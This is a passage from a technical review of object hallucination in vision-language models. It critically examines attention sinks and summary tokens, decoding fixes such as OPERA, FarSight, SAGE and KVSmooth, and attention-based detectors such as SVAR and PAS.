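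The first token of the sequence cannot be a summary token. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a left-to-right model this token attends only to itself, so its hidden state contains nothing about the prompt or the image. A full stop in the middle of a caption can attend to the image and all the text before it, so it could hold a summary, but a stripe in the attention plot does not show that it does.

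### Are sinks empty?

Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything besides absorb attention. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) supports the view that they don't have to. It adds a sink token to diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. The token improved the models even when its value vector was zero in every layer, which meant it could not carry content.

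In ordinary language models, the value vector of the first token is small but has a distinctive direction. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that it points slightly away from the value vectors of other tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and perplexity rose steadily. This suggests that the first token, which acts as an attention sink, does more than absorb attention, since shrinking its value vector should otherwise have made little difference.

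Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, also reject the idea that sinks are useless. They studied models that process video, audio and text together. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing one head that attends strongly to the sink improved the overall score on a hallucination benchmark by 1.4%, while removing another with a similar sink score lowered it by 3.9%. Suppressing attention to the sink by zeroing the largest component of its key vector reduced accuracy on a video benchmark from 65.8% to 61.3%.

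The drop in accuracy fits both views. A head that can no longer use the sink must attend to other tokens, which would do harm even if the sink were empty. Yoo and colleagues propose that the sink's value vector acts as a bias, adding nearly the same vector to every token's output. Such a bias can be important to the model without carrying any information about a particular picture, but the summary-token hypothesis requires the full stop to carry that information.

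Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, offer a way to tell the cases apart. Some sinks let a head do nothing, while others broadcast a shared vector to many tokens. Suppose a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's own value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

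$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 90% of the attention, the output has a length of at most 0.05, and the longest value vector has a length of 1, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.17. A sink with a value vector of ordinary length must therefore be adding something to the output.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a vision model without a language component. Do-nothing sinks were most common in its early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations. Broadcasting sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contribution did change the representations. But DINOv2-G lets every patch attend to every other, so we can't tell from these results which kind of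 sink a full stop in a LLaVA caption is.

Zhu and colleagues tried to turn an empty sink into a summary token. While the model reads the prompt, their method lets the first token attend to the whole prompt, including the image, in one layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 78.6%, and attention to the first token decreased. A sink can evidently carry useful information about the input if the model has a way to put it there.

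The benefit for object hallucination is less clear. On POPE, the yes/no test of whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.3% with the method, compared with 88.1% for step-by-step prompting and 89.2% for the plain question. Gemma-3-4B did worse with the method than with the plain question. POPE's questions are also short, so they don't test whether a better summary would help late in a long caption.

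*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) measured attention to the first token when a model lacked visual evidence. For 180 correctly named objects, it compared masking the relevant part of the image with masking an unrelated area of the same size. The first token's share of attention rose from 0.488 to 0.534, as expected if it absorbs attention that the image no longer attracts. But when the model went on to name an unsupported object, the first token's share fell by 0.127, while the current mention gained 0.103 and other recent text gained 0.019. Attention to the image did not change, so a measure of image attention alone would miss this shift within the text.

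### Hallucinations near punctuation

Huang and colleagues report that hallucinations often start within ten tokens of a columnar attention pattern. It is hard to tell which comes first, because a column becomes visible only after several later tokens have attended to the same earlier token. By then the model may already have written the hallucinated object, and attention from that object's tokens may have helped form the column.

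Shukla and Kira (2026) found in *SAGE* that 88.4% of hallucination errors on COCO and a second benchmark came within five tokens after a sink token. They identify sinks from a list rather than from measured attention. The list includes full stops, commas, colons, dashes and other punctuation, along with the words "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet". The figure therefore describes how often hallucinations closely follow punctuation and conjunctions, whether or not these attracted much attention in the captions.

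Neither paper compares its count with a base rate, such as the share of real objects that fall in the same window. Three LLaVA-1.5 captions printed in *OPERA*, about a surfer, a skateboarder and a stop sign and totaling 252 words, allow a rough estimate of chance. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one step, 56% of the words come within five steps after an item on Shukla and Kira's list. Without the opening sentences, where hallucinations are less common, the share is 68%. About half of the words after the opening sentences fall within the ten-token window if every full stop counts, and fewer if only some full stops produce a column.

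These shares come from only three captions, and they would be somewhat lower with real tokenizers, which split long words into several tokens. The 88.4% is still well above them, so hallucinations may cluster after punctuation more than other words do. But nouns are not spread evenly through a sentence, and ordinary grammar would put many real objects soon after a comma too. For example, the stop-sign caption continues "In the background, there are several people", which puts a new object four words after a comma. A fair comparison would use real objects from the same part of the same captions.

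Huang and colleagues' other evidence has a similar problem. They split captions of 5,000 COCO images at the summary tokens and calculated CHAIR separately for each segment. The scores rose with the number of summary tokens before the segment. But segments with more summary tokens before them also come later in the caption, where hallucinated objects tend to appear anyway. The same rise would appear even if summary tokens had no effect.

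Chen and colleagues asked models to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, instead of following the usual order. Hallucinations then occurred much earlier in the caption, where fewer full stops could have accumulated. Summary tokens might still contribute to some errors, but their number cannot fully explain the hallucinations.

*OPERA* prompted further work on why summary tokens might do harm. In *Intervening Anchor Token*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for penalising these tokens without analysing how they relate to hallucination. They trace excessive reliance on anchor tokens to the eigenvalues of the model's query and key matrices, and report that these eigenvalues correlate with hallucination in several models. The correlation is consistent with *OPERA*'s account, but it does not show that an individual error came from a summary token.

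### Paragraph breaks

A paragraph break is also a token with little meaning of its own, and researchers can add or remove it without changing the words before it. In *Skip \n*, Han, Bai and colleagues (2024) had six models describe 5,000 COCO images and compared the text before and after a break. The share of hallucinated objects at least doubled after the break in every model, rising from 7.4% to 28.1% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Text after a break always comes later in the description, so this comparison alone, like the one in *OPERA*, can't separate the effect of the break from the effect of position.

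Han and colleagues then inserted breaks themselves. When they put one after the third full stop in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, CHAIR_I increased from 15.4% to 17.0% and CHAIR_S from 51.7% to 60.6%. A break after the first full stop had a smaller effect, and in BakLLaVA it slightly reduced both scores. If the break makes captions longer, that could explain part of the increase in CHAIR_S.

They also ran the reverse test, preventing the model from producing line breaks and cutting the original captions to the same length for comparison. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_I fell from 13.2% to 11.4%, while InstructBLIP's did not change. This is better evidence than a count of nearby errors, because the researchers changed the token and controlled for length. It suggests that line breaks contribute to hallucination in some models, although the effect is much smaller than the difference in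 hallucination between text before and after a break.

Han and colleagues explain the effect without relying on attention. In the training data, the subject often changes after a paragraph break, so the model has learned to move on to something new there, even if it has already described what it can recognise. They did not find the problem in GPT-4. Shukla and Kira also describe punctuation as a point where the model moves from one concept to the next. A change of subject would produce errors after full stops even if no later token attended to the full stops. To separate the two explanations, researchers could leave the full stop in the caption and block attention to it, much as Wang and colleagues blocked the connections into label words.

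## How do decoding methods use the columnar pattern to prevent hallucinations?

*OPERA* changes only how the model chooses its next token, steering it away from text in which many tokens attend strongly to the same earlier one. Later methods change the attention scores, or the keys and values that later tokens use.

### The penalty in OPERA

OPERA's beam search keeps five partial captions and considers the five most probable next tokens for each. It runs the model on each candidate to see how the new token would attend to earlier ones.

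It then looks at a window of recent generated tokens, leaving out the image and the prompt. For each pair of tokens it keeps the highest weight from any head, renormalises the values and multiplies them by 50. Each column of the resulting grid holds the weights that one token receives from itself and from the tokens after it. OPERA multiplies the numbers in each column together, and the largest product becomes the penalty:

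$$\phi = \max_j \prod_{i=j}^{t} 50\,\omega_{i,j}$$

Here *t* is the position of the candidate token, and *j* runs over the tokens in the window. With the scaling, weights above 0.02 increase a product and weights below 0.02 reduce it. Without the scaling, every factor would be at most 1, and the oldest columns, which have the most factors, would tend to have the smallest products.

Suppose the window holds a full stop, the word "There" and the candidate "are", with these scaled weights:

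| Attending token | Weight on full stop | Weight on "There" | Weight on "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 2 | | |
| "There" | 2.5 | 0.5 | |
| "are" | 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Product | 10 | 0.375 | 0.8 |

The penalty is 10, and OPERA subtracts it from the logit of "are", the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. If the candidate "is" put a scaled weight of only 0.6 on the full stop, its product for that column would be 3. If its other columns had smaller products, its penalty would be 7 lower than that of "are", which would multiply its odds relative to "are" by about 1,100. Only differences between candidates matter, since subtracting the same number from every logit would not change the probabilities. The penalty also counts towards the score of the whole caption, so captions that keep producing strong columns tend to drop out of the search.

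### Going back to the summary token

The penalty has limited effect because a column takes several tokens to become visible. If a full stop receives a scaled weight of 1.5 from itself and from every later token, the product of these weights is only 2.25 after one more token, but 58 once the column has ten entries. By then all five captions may contain a hallucinated object, in which case the penalty cannot help select a better one.

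OPERA therefore has a rollback rule. For each recent token, it records which column had the largest product at that point. If the same column comes up at least 15 times, OPERA goes back to the token at the top of that column, deletes everything after it and chooses a different next token. It returns to the same token at most five times before stepping back one token further. Apart from that step, a rollback can't go to an earlier token than the previous rollback did.

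The rule does not distinguish wrong words from correct ones, so it deletes both. It may also shorten captions, because the model can end the caption instead of starting a new sentence. Huang and colleagues observed this when a model kept repeating a sentence. The repetitions produced regularly spaced columns, and going back allowed the model to choose the end marker instead.

### Results on the 2023 models

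Huang and colleagues tested OPERA on 500 COCO images, allowing up to 512 tokens per caption. The table gives CHAIR_S, the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object:

| Decoding | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.8 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 55.8 |
| Beam search | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Beam search with penalty | 48.2 | 27.4 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| OPERA (penalty and rollback) | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 |

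On Shikra, OPERA reduced CHAIR_S from 55.8% with greedy decoding to 36.2%. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced CHAIR_S from 45.0% to 44.6%, which is not a clear improvement because the standard error of such a percentage on 500 captions is about 2 points. Ordinary beam search is a fairer comparison because OPERA builds on it, and compared with beam search, OPERA lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S by 4.2 points. In every model, the penalty contributed more to the improvement over beam search than the rollback did.

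CHAIR_I, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, changed less. On Shikra, it was 13.3% with beam search, 13.9% with the penalty alone and 12.1% with the full method. The penalty alone therefore produced fewer captions with errors but a slightly higher error rate per object. This can happen when captions mention fewer objects, or when errors are concentrated in fewer captions. Huang and colleagues report that OPERA shortened descriptions slightly, which they attribute to the removal of hallucinated content. They do not report recall, so the CHAIR results do not show how many real objects OPERA also removed.

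A second test reduced the influence of length by limiting captions to 64 tokens. CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 18.8% with beam search to 14.2% with OPERA, and on Shikra from 20.2% to 14.2%. This is better evidence that OPERA does more than end captions early. However, the relative reduction in three of the four models was at least as large in the short captions as in the long ones, which fits less well with the idea that summary tokens cause hallucinations by accumulating.

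OPERA improved results on POPE only marginally, raising the average F1 from 84.9 with beam search to 85.4 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 82.5 to 82.7 on Shikra. Huang and colleagues say the answers are too short for a strong column to form. They also list errors that OPERA cannot correct in longer texts. Going back does not make the model's perception more accurate if it mistakes one shape for another, and there may be no good alternative among the candidates if it associates roads with cars strongly enough.

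The best settings differ between models. LLaVA-1.5 had its lowest CHAIR_S, 41.2%, with two candidate tokens per caption. With eight, it scored 49.0%, no better than beam search. Shikra improved from 43.0% to 33.3% over the same range. Raising the threshold for going back from 5 to 25 lowered InstructBLIP's score from 52.0% to 41.8%, but a higher threshold made little difference to LLaVA-1.5. Multiplying the penalty by 0.1 or by 10 gave LLaVA-1.5 the same score, 46.4%. Huang and colleagues consider the method robust because most settings beat beam search. But if the penalty works by discouraging columns, it is odd that its strength has no clear relation to the result.

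### Later tests of OPERA, and its cost

In *KVSmooth*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran OPERA on three of these models. On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's CHAIR_S was 44.2%, close to the original figure but worse than ordinary decoding's 41.8%. It was also worse on InstructBLIP, at 68.0% against 61.4%, but better on MiniGPT-4 by 4.4 points. The FarSight paper reports a score on LLaVA-1.5 of 45.2% for OPERA and 48.0% for the ordinary model. OPERA's result on LLaVA-1.5 is thus fairly stable across these papers, and whether it appears to help depends on the baseline.

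Huang and colleagues call OPERA a "nearly free lunch" because it needs no extra training or data, but it takes more time and memory to run. Jiang and colleagues measured 34.6 seconds per LLaVA-1.5 caption with OPERA, compared with 3.4 seconds for ordinary decoding, and peak memory rose from 14.6 to 19.5 gigabytes. OPERA's successors avoid most of this increase because they search through fewer alternative continuations.

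### TAME: changing how concentrated attention is

In *Intervening Anchor Token*, Tang and colleagues argue that penalising summary tokens is unnecessary. Their method, TAME, instead acts on the query and key computation that makes attention concentrate on a few tokens. They want to keep some concentration because uniform attention gives every token nearly the same mixture of information, and over many layers the model stops being able to tell them apart.

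They define a token's propagation probability as the chance that it contributes to the attention output, under a simplified, piecewise linear version of softmax. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, captions with hallucinations tended to have higher propagation probabilities than captions without. For token *i* in a sequence of *T* tokens, the simplified attention weight is approximately normal, with mean and variance

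$$\mu_i = \left(\frac{i}{T}-\frac{1}{2}\right)\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W)}{\sqrt d}, \qquad v_i = \left(\frac{2i^2}{T^2}+\frac{7}{12}\right)\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W^2)}{d}$$

The propagation probability is the chance that this weight lies between 0 and 1. The matrix *W* combines the query and key parameters with the covariance of the token vectors, and *d* is their dimension. tr(*W*) is the sum of the eigenvalues of *W*, and tr(*W*²) is the sum of their squares. Attention concentrates on tokens at particular positions when the eigenvalues cluster around a value other than zero, and is more even when they average zero with a moderate spread. Tang and colleagues attribute hallucination to eigenvalues with a non-zero average and what they call a polarized variance, and TAME adjusts the variance while the model generates text.

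The derivation assumes that tokens are independent draws from one normal distribution, so a token's propagation probability depends on its relative position and on the eigenvalues, but not on what the token is. The theory can therefore explain why attention concentrates on some tokens, but not why it concentrates on a summary token such as a full stop rather than on the noun before it.

Tang and colleagues report that TAME reduced the percentage of hallucinated objects without adding inference time, in contrast to decoding strategies that double or triple it. But changing the query and key computation affects attention to every token, so a lower hallucination rate would not show that anchor tokens are the cause.

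### FarSight: somewhere else for attention to go

FarSight creates its extra slots in the softmax by changing the causal mask, the rule that prevents a token from attending to later ones. The usual mask gives those later positions a score of minus infinity, so they receive no attention. Tang and colleagues instead give them finite scores that fall with distance:

$$\text{score}_{i,j} = -0.8\,(j-i) \quad \text{for } j>i$$

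The softmax therefore assigns some attention to these positions, which Tang and colleagues call attention registers. Setting this attention to zero afterwards prevents earlier tokens from receiving information from later ones. The registers are meant to take attention that would otherwise go to uninformative tokens such as punctuation or background patches.

The share of attention the registers absorb depends on the absolute level of the real tokens' scores, whereas ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With a decay of 0.8 per position, the registers together add at most 0.82 to the softmax denominator. They take about 0.1% of the attention if 600 real tokens each have a score of 0, and about 35% if each has a score of −6. So the registers would absorb the most attention in heads where no real token matches the query well.

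In FarSight's equations, token *i* in a sequence of *n* gets *n* − *i* registers, so the newest token, which the model uses to predict the next word, gets none. Unless the implementation reserves space for future tokens, FarSight can affect that prediction only through the hidden states of earlier tokens. The published pseudocode also multiplies the real scores by the decay factor, which the equations do not. Multiplying scores by 0.8 flattens the attention distribution, which would weaken columns even without registers and may explain part of the results.

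On LLaVA-1.5, FarSight reduced CHAIR_S from 48.0% to 41.6% and CHAIR_I from 13.9% to 13.2%. OPERA's CHAIR_I was lower in the same comparison, at 12.7%. Unlike OPERA, FarSight also clearly improved the short answers on POPE, from 82.8 to 86.1 on the popular questions. Summary tokens in a growing caption can't explain that improvement. Tang and colleagues also tried filling the registers with zeros or a fixed value of 0.001, but both gave worse results than scores that fall with distance.

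Tang and colleagues tested FarSight on several models newer than LLaVA-1.5, most of them built for video. CHAIR_S fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on Video-LLaVA and from 52.3% to 48.9% on Chat-UniVi. On Video-LLaMA2, a 2024 model, accuracy on one set of questions about videos rose from 70.9% to 73.8%. They say that FarSight adds no inference time, which is plausible because it changes only the mask.

### SAGE: checking the picture at punctuation

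Shukla and Kira use likely sink tokens to decide when to check a caption against the image. SAGE runs a check whenever the model writes a punctuation mark or conjunction from its list, in three steps:

1. A grammar tool picks out the nouns, adjectives and noun phrases written since the previous sink token.
2. SAGE makes two maps of the image. One shows where the sink token attends in the middle layers, using the head with the most image attention. The other uses Grad-CAM, a method that traces gradients back from the model's scores for the chosen words to find the image regions that most affect them.
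3. SAGE divides the area that the two maps share by the area they cover together. If the result is above 0.5, it sharpens attention on the same regions for the text that follows. Otherwise, it spreads attention over more of the image.

Agreement between the maps does not prove that the object is present. If the model attends to one object and gives it the wrong name, Grad-CAM may mark the same object, and SAGE would then reinforce the mistake. Shukla and Kira acknowledge that the method can fail when both maps are wrong.

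On LLaVA-1.5, SAGE had a CHAIR_S of 21.3%, compared with 45.2% for OPERA and 25.7% for the best of the other methods. On the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, SAGE had 21.1% and OPERA had 23.7%, but another method, LVLMs-Saliency, did better than both with 20.1%. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 57.2% of the annotated objects with SAGE and 45.3% with OPERA, so SAGE's advantage over OPERA does not come simply from naming fewer objects. The main comparison doesn't include ordinary decoding, so it is unclear how much SAGE improves on an unmodified model.

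The 21.3% is an average over captions limited to 256 tokens and captions limited to 512. In a separate table comparing settings at the 512-token limit, the same settings gave 29.7%. LLaVA-1.5's captions usually run to about 100 words, so the limit alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the two tables may use different images.

Timing made a large difference. When SAGE adjusted attention every ten tokens instead of at sink tokens, CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 21.3% to 39.4%, and without Grad-CAM it was 47.4%. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the fixed schedule gave 34.6%, while Xie and colleagues measured 24.8% for ordinary decoding of the same model in a separate test. Adjusting attention at the wrong moments may therefore increase hallucination, and sink tokens may do better partly because they avoid this. The comparison shows that sink tokens are useful points to intervene, but the reason may not be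 the attention they attract. Punctuation also marks the end of a phrase, when there is a complete description to check, and this would be useful whether or not the token attracts attention.

The test of whether SAGE needs both sharpening and spreading is harder to interpret. Shukla and Kira set the factor for one of the two to 0 to switch it off, and CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 rose above 55%. But the factor multiplies the attention values, so 1 would leave them unchanged, while 0 would erase the differences between image regions or remove the attention entirely. The appendix also lists factors below 1 for sharpening and above 1 for spreading, the reverse of the method description, perhaps because the labels are swapped.

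SAGE added 10.8% to decoding time on average, and Grad-CAM accounted for 7.6 points of that. SAGE helps little with one-word answers, which may contain no punctuation or conjunction to trigger a check.

### KVSmooth: an explanation of why sinks do harm

Jiang and colleagues propose that a future sink can be recognised from its own attention weights when the model writes it. They measure the entropy of these weights, which is high when they are spread evenly. Four equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17.

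A token that attends evenly to all earlier tokens ends up with a hidden state close to the average of theirs. According to Jiang and colleagues, this average state matches many later queries, so the token attracts attention and becomes a sink. But averaging blurs visual details, and the distortion accumulates as later tokens attend to the sink. The researchers suggest that such tokens appear when a language model sums up what it has mentioned and moves on to something new.

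The evidence for this chain is limited. Jiang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between a token's entropy and the attention it later receives. But both quantities are positive, and cosine similarity is high between positive quantities even when they are unrelated. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. Unless Jiang and colleagues first subtracted each quantity's average, which they do not mention doing, 0.79 is little evidence that high entropy predicts a sink.

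They also tracked the logits of objects in captions of 200 images. As the caption progressed, the logits of real objects fell and the logits of hallucinated objects rose. Part of this would happen even without sinks, because the model tends to mention real objects early and hallucinated ones late, and an object's logit has to be high when the model is about to name it. Jiang and colleagues describe the link between entropy and rising hallucination scores as causal, but they measured a weak positive correlation.

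The method itself blends each new token's key and value with those of the token before it:

$$\hat K_t = (1-\lambda_t)K_t + \lambda_t \hat K_{t-1}, \qquad \hat V_t = (1-\lambda_t)V_t + \lambda_t \hat V_{t-1}$$

The higher a token's entropy, the larger $\lambda_t$ and the stronger the smoothing. KVSmooth compares the token with a queue of the 15 latest tokens. If 12 of them have lower entropy, $\lambda_t$ is 12/15, or 0.8, and the token keeps 20% of its own key and value. KVSmooth also keeps $\lambda_t$ within 0.2 of a reference value chosen for each model, which is 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5. Even the token with the lowest entropy therefore gets a $\lambda_t$ of at least 0.7. As a result, KVSmooth strongly smooths all the text that LLaVA-1.5 generates, and it smooths sink tokens somewhat more than the rest.

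The results on LLaVA-1.5 are still the strongest of this group when both errors and missed objects are considered. CHAIR_S fell from 41.8% to 18.2%, while the F1 score for the objects named rose from 77.5 to 79.2. CHAIR_S also fell from 31.8% to 17.0% on MiniGPT-4 and from 61.4% to 42.2% on InstructBLIP, and F1 rose on both. The results on AMBER were less consistent. LLaVA-1.5 covered as many real objects as before and hallucinated less, but MiniGPT-4's coverage fell from 63.3% to 59.5%, and the share of hallucinated objects among those it mentioned rose from 15.3% to 17.8%.

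KVSmooth took 3.6 seconds to generate each caption with LLaVA-1.5, about 7% longer than ordinary decoding, and used no more memory. Jiang and colleagues did not test any model newer than LLaVA-1.5.

Adapting the smoothing to entropy seems to matter. With a constant λ across tokens, CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 was 36.2% at the same F1 of 79.2. However, Jiang and colleagues chose the constant that gave the highest F1, and a larger one might have lowered CHAIR_S further but made the captions less complete.

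Another comparison by Jiang and colleagues bears on whether sinks do harm by attracting attention or by what they pass on. Smoothing only the keys, which affect how much attention a token draws, reduced CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 to 35.6%. Also smoothing the values, which determine what a token passes on, reduced it to 18.2%. On InstructBLIP, smoothing only the keys raised CHAIR_S from 61.4% to 73.2%, while smoothing both lowered it to 42.2%. What text tokens pass on thus appears to matter at least as much as how much attention they draw, although the researchers did not test smoothing the values alone.

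## How well does the amount of image attention flag a hallucinated object?

Decoding methods try to prevent hallucinations while the model writes, whereas a detector estimates which objects in a caption are hallucinated without changing it. In *Devils in Middle Layers*, Jiang and colleagues used a single number per word, the amount of attention on the image, and reached an AUROC of 74% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Trained classifiers that use the attention of individual heads can reach about 90% on data like their training data, but one did much worse on new images.

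### The visual attention ratio and SVAR

The visual attention ratio (VAR) of a word *y* is its image attention in one head *h* of one layer *ℓ*. SVAR averages this over all *H* heads and adds up the averages over a range of layers, which for LLaVA-1.5 runs from 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR}_{5-18}(y)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y)$$

The range covers 14 layers, so the score can be anywhere from 0 to 14. A score of 1.4 means that the heads put an average of 10% of their attention on the image.

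Jiang and colleagues chose these layers by studying how the model processes real objects. Image attention stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26. They then applied the logit lens to each layer's attention output to measure the probability of the object the model was about to name. This probability was low in layers 5 to 18 and higher in layers 19 to 26. The image tokens also begin to decode into words that match the picture at layer 19.

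They conclude that the model works in two stages. In layers 5 to 18, which they call visual information enrichment, the model transfers information from the image to the word being generated. In layers 19 to 26, which they call semantic refinement, it interprets that information as words. If too little information is transferred in the first stage, the model may pick the wrong object in the second.

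The account depends heavily on the logit lens. Layers 5 to 18 may already identify the object in a form that the lens doesn't detect, and the two stages would then differ more in how they represent the object than in what they do. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of layer boundaries is somewhat subjective. They used layers 3 to 14 for MiniGPT-4 and 3 to 13 for Shikra, and suggest that a model could learn the weight of each layer instead.

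### How far apart are real and hallucinated objects?

To test SVAR, Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images in detail with greedy decoding. They used the COCO annotations to label each object the model mentioned as real or hallucinated. If an object's name took several tokens, they kept only the first. This left 4,397 tokens for real objects and 1,842 for hallucinated ones.

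The next table gives the average SVAR in four models, with the average share of attention per layer in brackets. The last column shows the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores, calculated from the published t-tests.

| Model | Layers | Real objects | Hallucinated objects | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 (12%) | 1.25 (9%) | 0.90 |
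| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 (11%) | 1.06 (8%) | 0.92 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3–14 | 2.25 (19%) | 1.67 (14%) | 0.81 |
| Shikra | 3–13 | 5.86 (53%) | 5.43 (49%) | 0.63 |

Each test included thousands of words, so chance cannot explain these differences, but the two groups still overlap a lot. If both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a gap of 0.90 standard deviations would give an AUROC of 74%, the value Jiang and colleagues measured. A threshold halfway between the averages would then flag 67% of the hallucinated objects (about 1,240) and 33% of the real ones (about 1,435), so more than half of the flagged objects would be real.

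The detector's average precision is 88%, but random guessing would score 70%, because real objects are the positive class and make up 70% of the words. Averaged over all levels of recall, 12% of the words the detector accepts as real are hallucinated, compared with 30% if it accepted everything. That is a useful improvement, but average precision here does not measure how many of the detector's warnings are correct.

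SVAR outperformed internal confidence by 8.8% in AUROC and 3.5% in average precision. Internal confidence is an earlier method that uses the logit lens to find the object's highest probability across all image tokens and layers. On Shikra, the two methods performed about equally. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Shikra puts very high attention on the image in nearly every layer, so attention can differ less between real and hallucinated objects.

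SVAR also works on some newer models. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, measured an AUROC of 74.2% on captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 82.5% on captions by InternVL-2.5-4B. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they got 80.9%, about seven points more than the original figure, so small differences between detectors from different papers mean little. On POPE's yes/no questions, SVAR scored only 62.5% to 70.2% across the three models, while the entropy of the model's output probabilities, a standard uncertainty measure, scored above 80% on all three.

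*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) points out that the contributions of image tokens to an answer can cancel each other out even when their attention weights are high, which may explain part of the overlap.

### Training a network on separate heads

SVAR gives every head the same weight. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small two-layer neural network that receives the VAR of each head separately, 448 numbers for layers 5 to 18. They used 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. The results, in percent:

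| Layers | 0–4 | 5–18 | 19–26 | 27–31 | 0–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 89.57 | 90.19 | 87.34 | 84.30 | 90.28 |
| Accuracy | 82.61 | 84.46 | 81.49 | 77.72 | 84.46 |
| Recall | 66.22 | 72.34 | 68.88 | 63.56 | 71.28 |

With layers 5 to 18, the network detected 72% of the hallucinated objects. Its accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about one real object in ten, so about three quarters of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. Calling every object real would give an accuracy of about 70% on these data, and more than 84% on a larger sample of LLaVA-1.5 captions described in *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for comparing detectors.

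The test may somewhat overstate the network's performance. Jiang and colleagues searched for the best network size and learning rate but describe no separate validation set. They also do not say whether they kept all the words from each image on the same side of the split. Wen and colleagues kept them together in their comparison to prevent information about an image from leaking into the test.

The network did almost as well with layers 0 to 4 as with layers 5 to 18. The 0.6-point difference is smaller than the standard error for a test set of this size, which is about one point. Jiang and colleagues argue that other layers also contain information about hallucination, but in an implicit form that a network has to learn. They argue that the pattern in layers 5 to 18 is explicit enough to detect with a simple sum.

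The gradual fall of image attention over a caption could also explain why attention from so many layers can be used to flag hallucinations. Nearly all heads in LLaVA-1.5 show this fall, so a network could use almost any set of them to estimate how far the caption has progressed. Because hallucinated objects tend to come late, this estimate would help flag them even if the network detected nothing about the object itself. An AUROC of 90% is therefore weak evidence that hallucinations originate in layers 5 to 18.

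### Attention to the text already written

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measure how much attention goes to the text the model has already generated, which they call the prelim. Their Prelim Attention Score for the object token at position *k* is

$$\text{PAS}(y_k)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1}\omega^{(0,h)}_{k,j}$$

Here *m* is the number of image and prompt tokens, so the inner sum runs over the generated tokens before the object. The score uses only layer 0, the first layer, which tended to give the best results in the paper's tests. A high score flags the object as a possible hallucination. PAS does not equal 1 minus image attention, because the prompt and the start-of-sequence token also receive attention.

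The score rests on the hypothesis that an object is probably hallucinated if the model's choice depends on the earlier text and not on the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues first tried to measure this dependence directly, as the amount by which the image reduces the model's uncertainty about the next word:

$$\text{dependence} = \text{entropy}(Y_k \mid \text{text}) - \text{entropy}(Y_k \mid \text{text, image})$$

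They estimated the first term by averaging the model's predictions for the same text paired with other images. They used one image for each type of object, so every check on COCO needs 80 extra runs of the model.

The difference in entropy can miss the image's effect on which word the model chooses. If the text alone makes the model confident of "fork" and the image makes it equally confident of "spoon", the entropy hardly changes. Measuring the distance between the whole distributions avoids this problem, as does comparing the object's logits with and without the right image. Averaged over three models and two datasets, the AUROC was 74.5% for the entropy difference, 80.2% for the distance between distributions and 82.2% for the logit comparison.

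PAS reached 85.0% without any extra runs. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute its advantage over the direct measures it is meant to replace to noise in the estimate from a limited set of images. PAS may also do better because it picks up something other than dependence on the image. On MiniGPT-4, however, comparing logits gave a higher AUROC than PAS on both datasets.

The next table compares PAS with SVAR on COCO and on Pascal VOC, an older collection of photographs with 20 types of object.

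| Model | SVAR, COCO | PAS, COCO | SVAR, VOC | PAS, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.5 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| Shikra | 71.9 | 84.5 | 72.9 | 85.3 |

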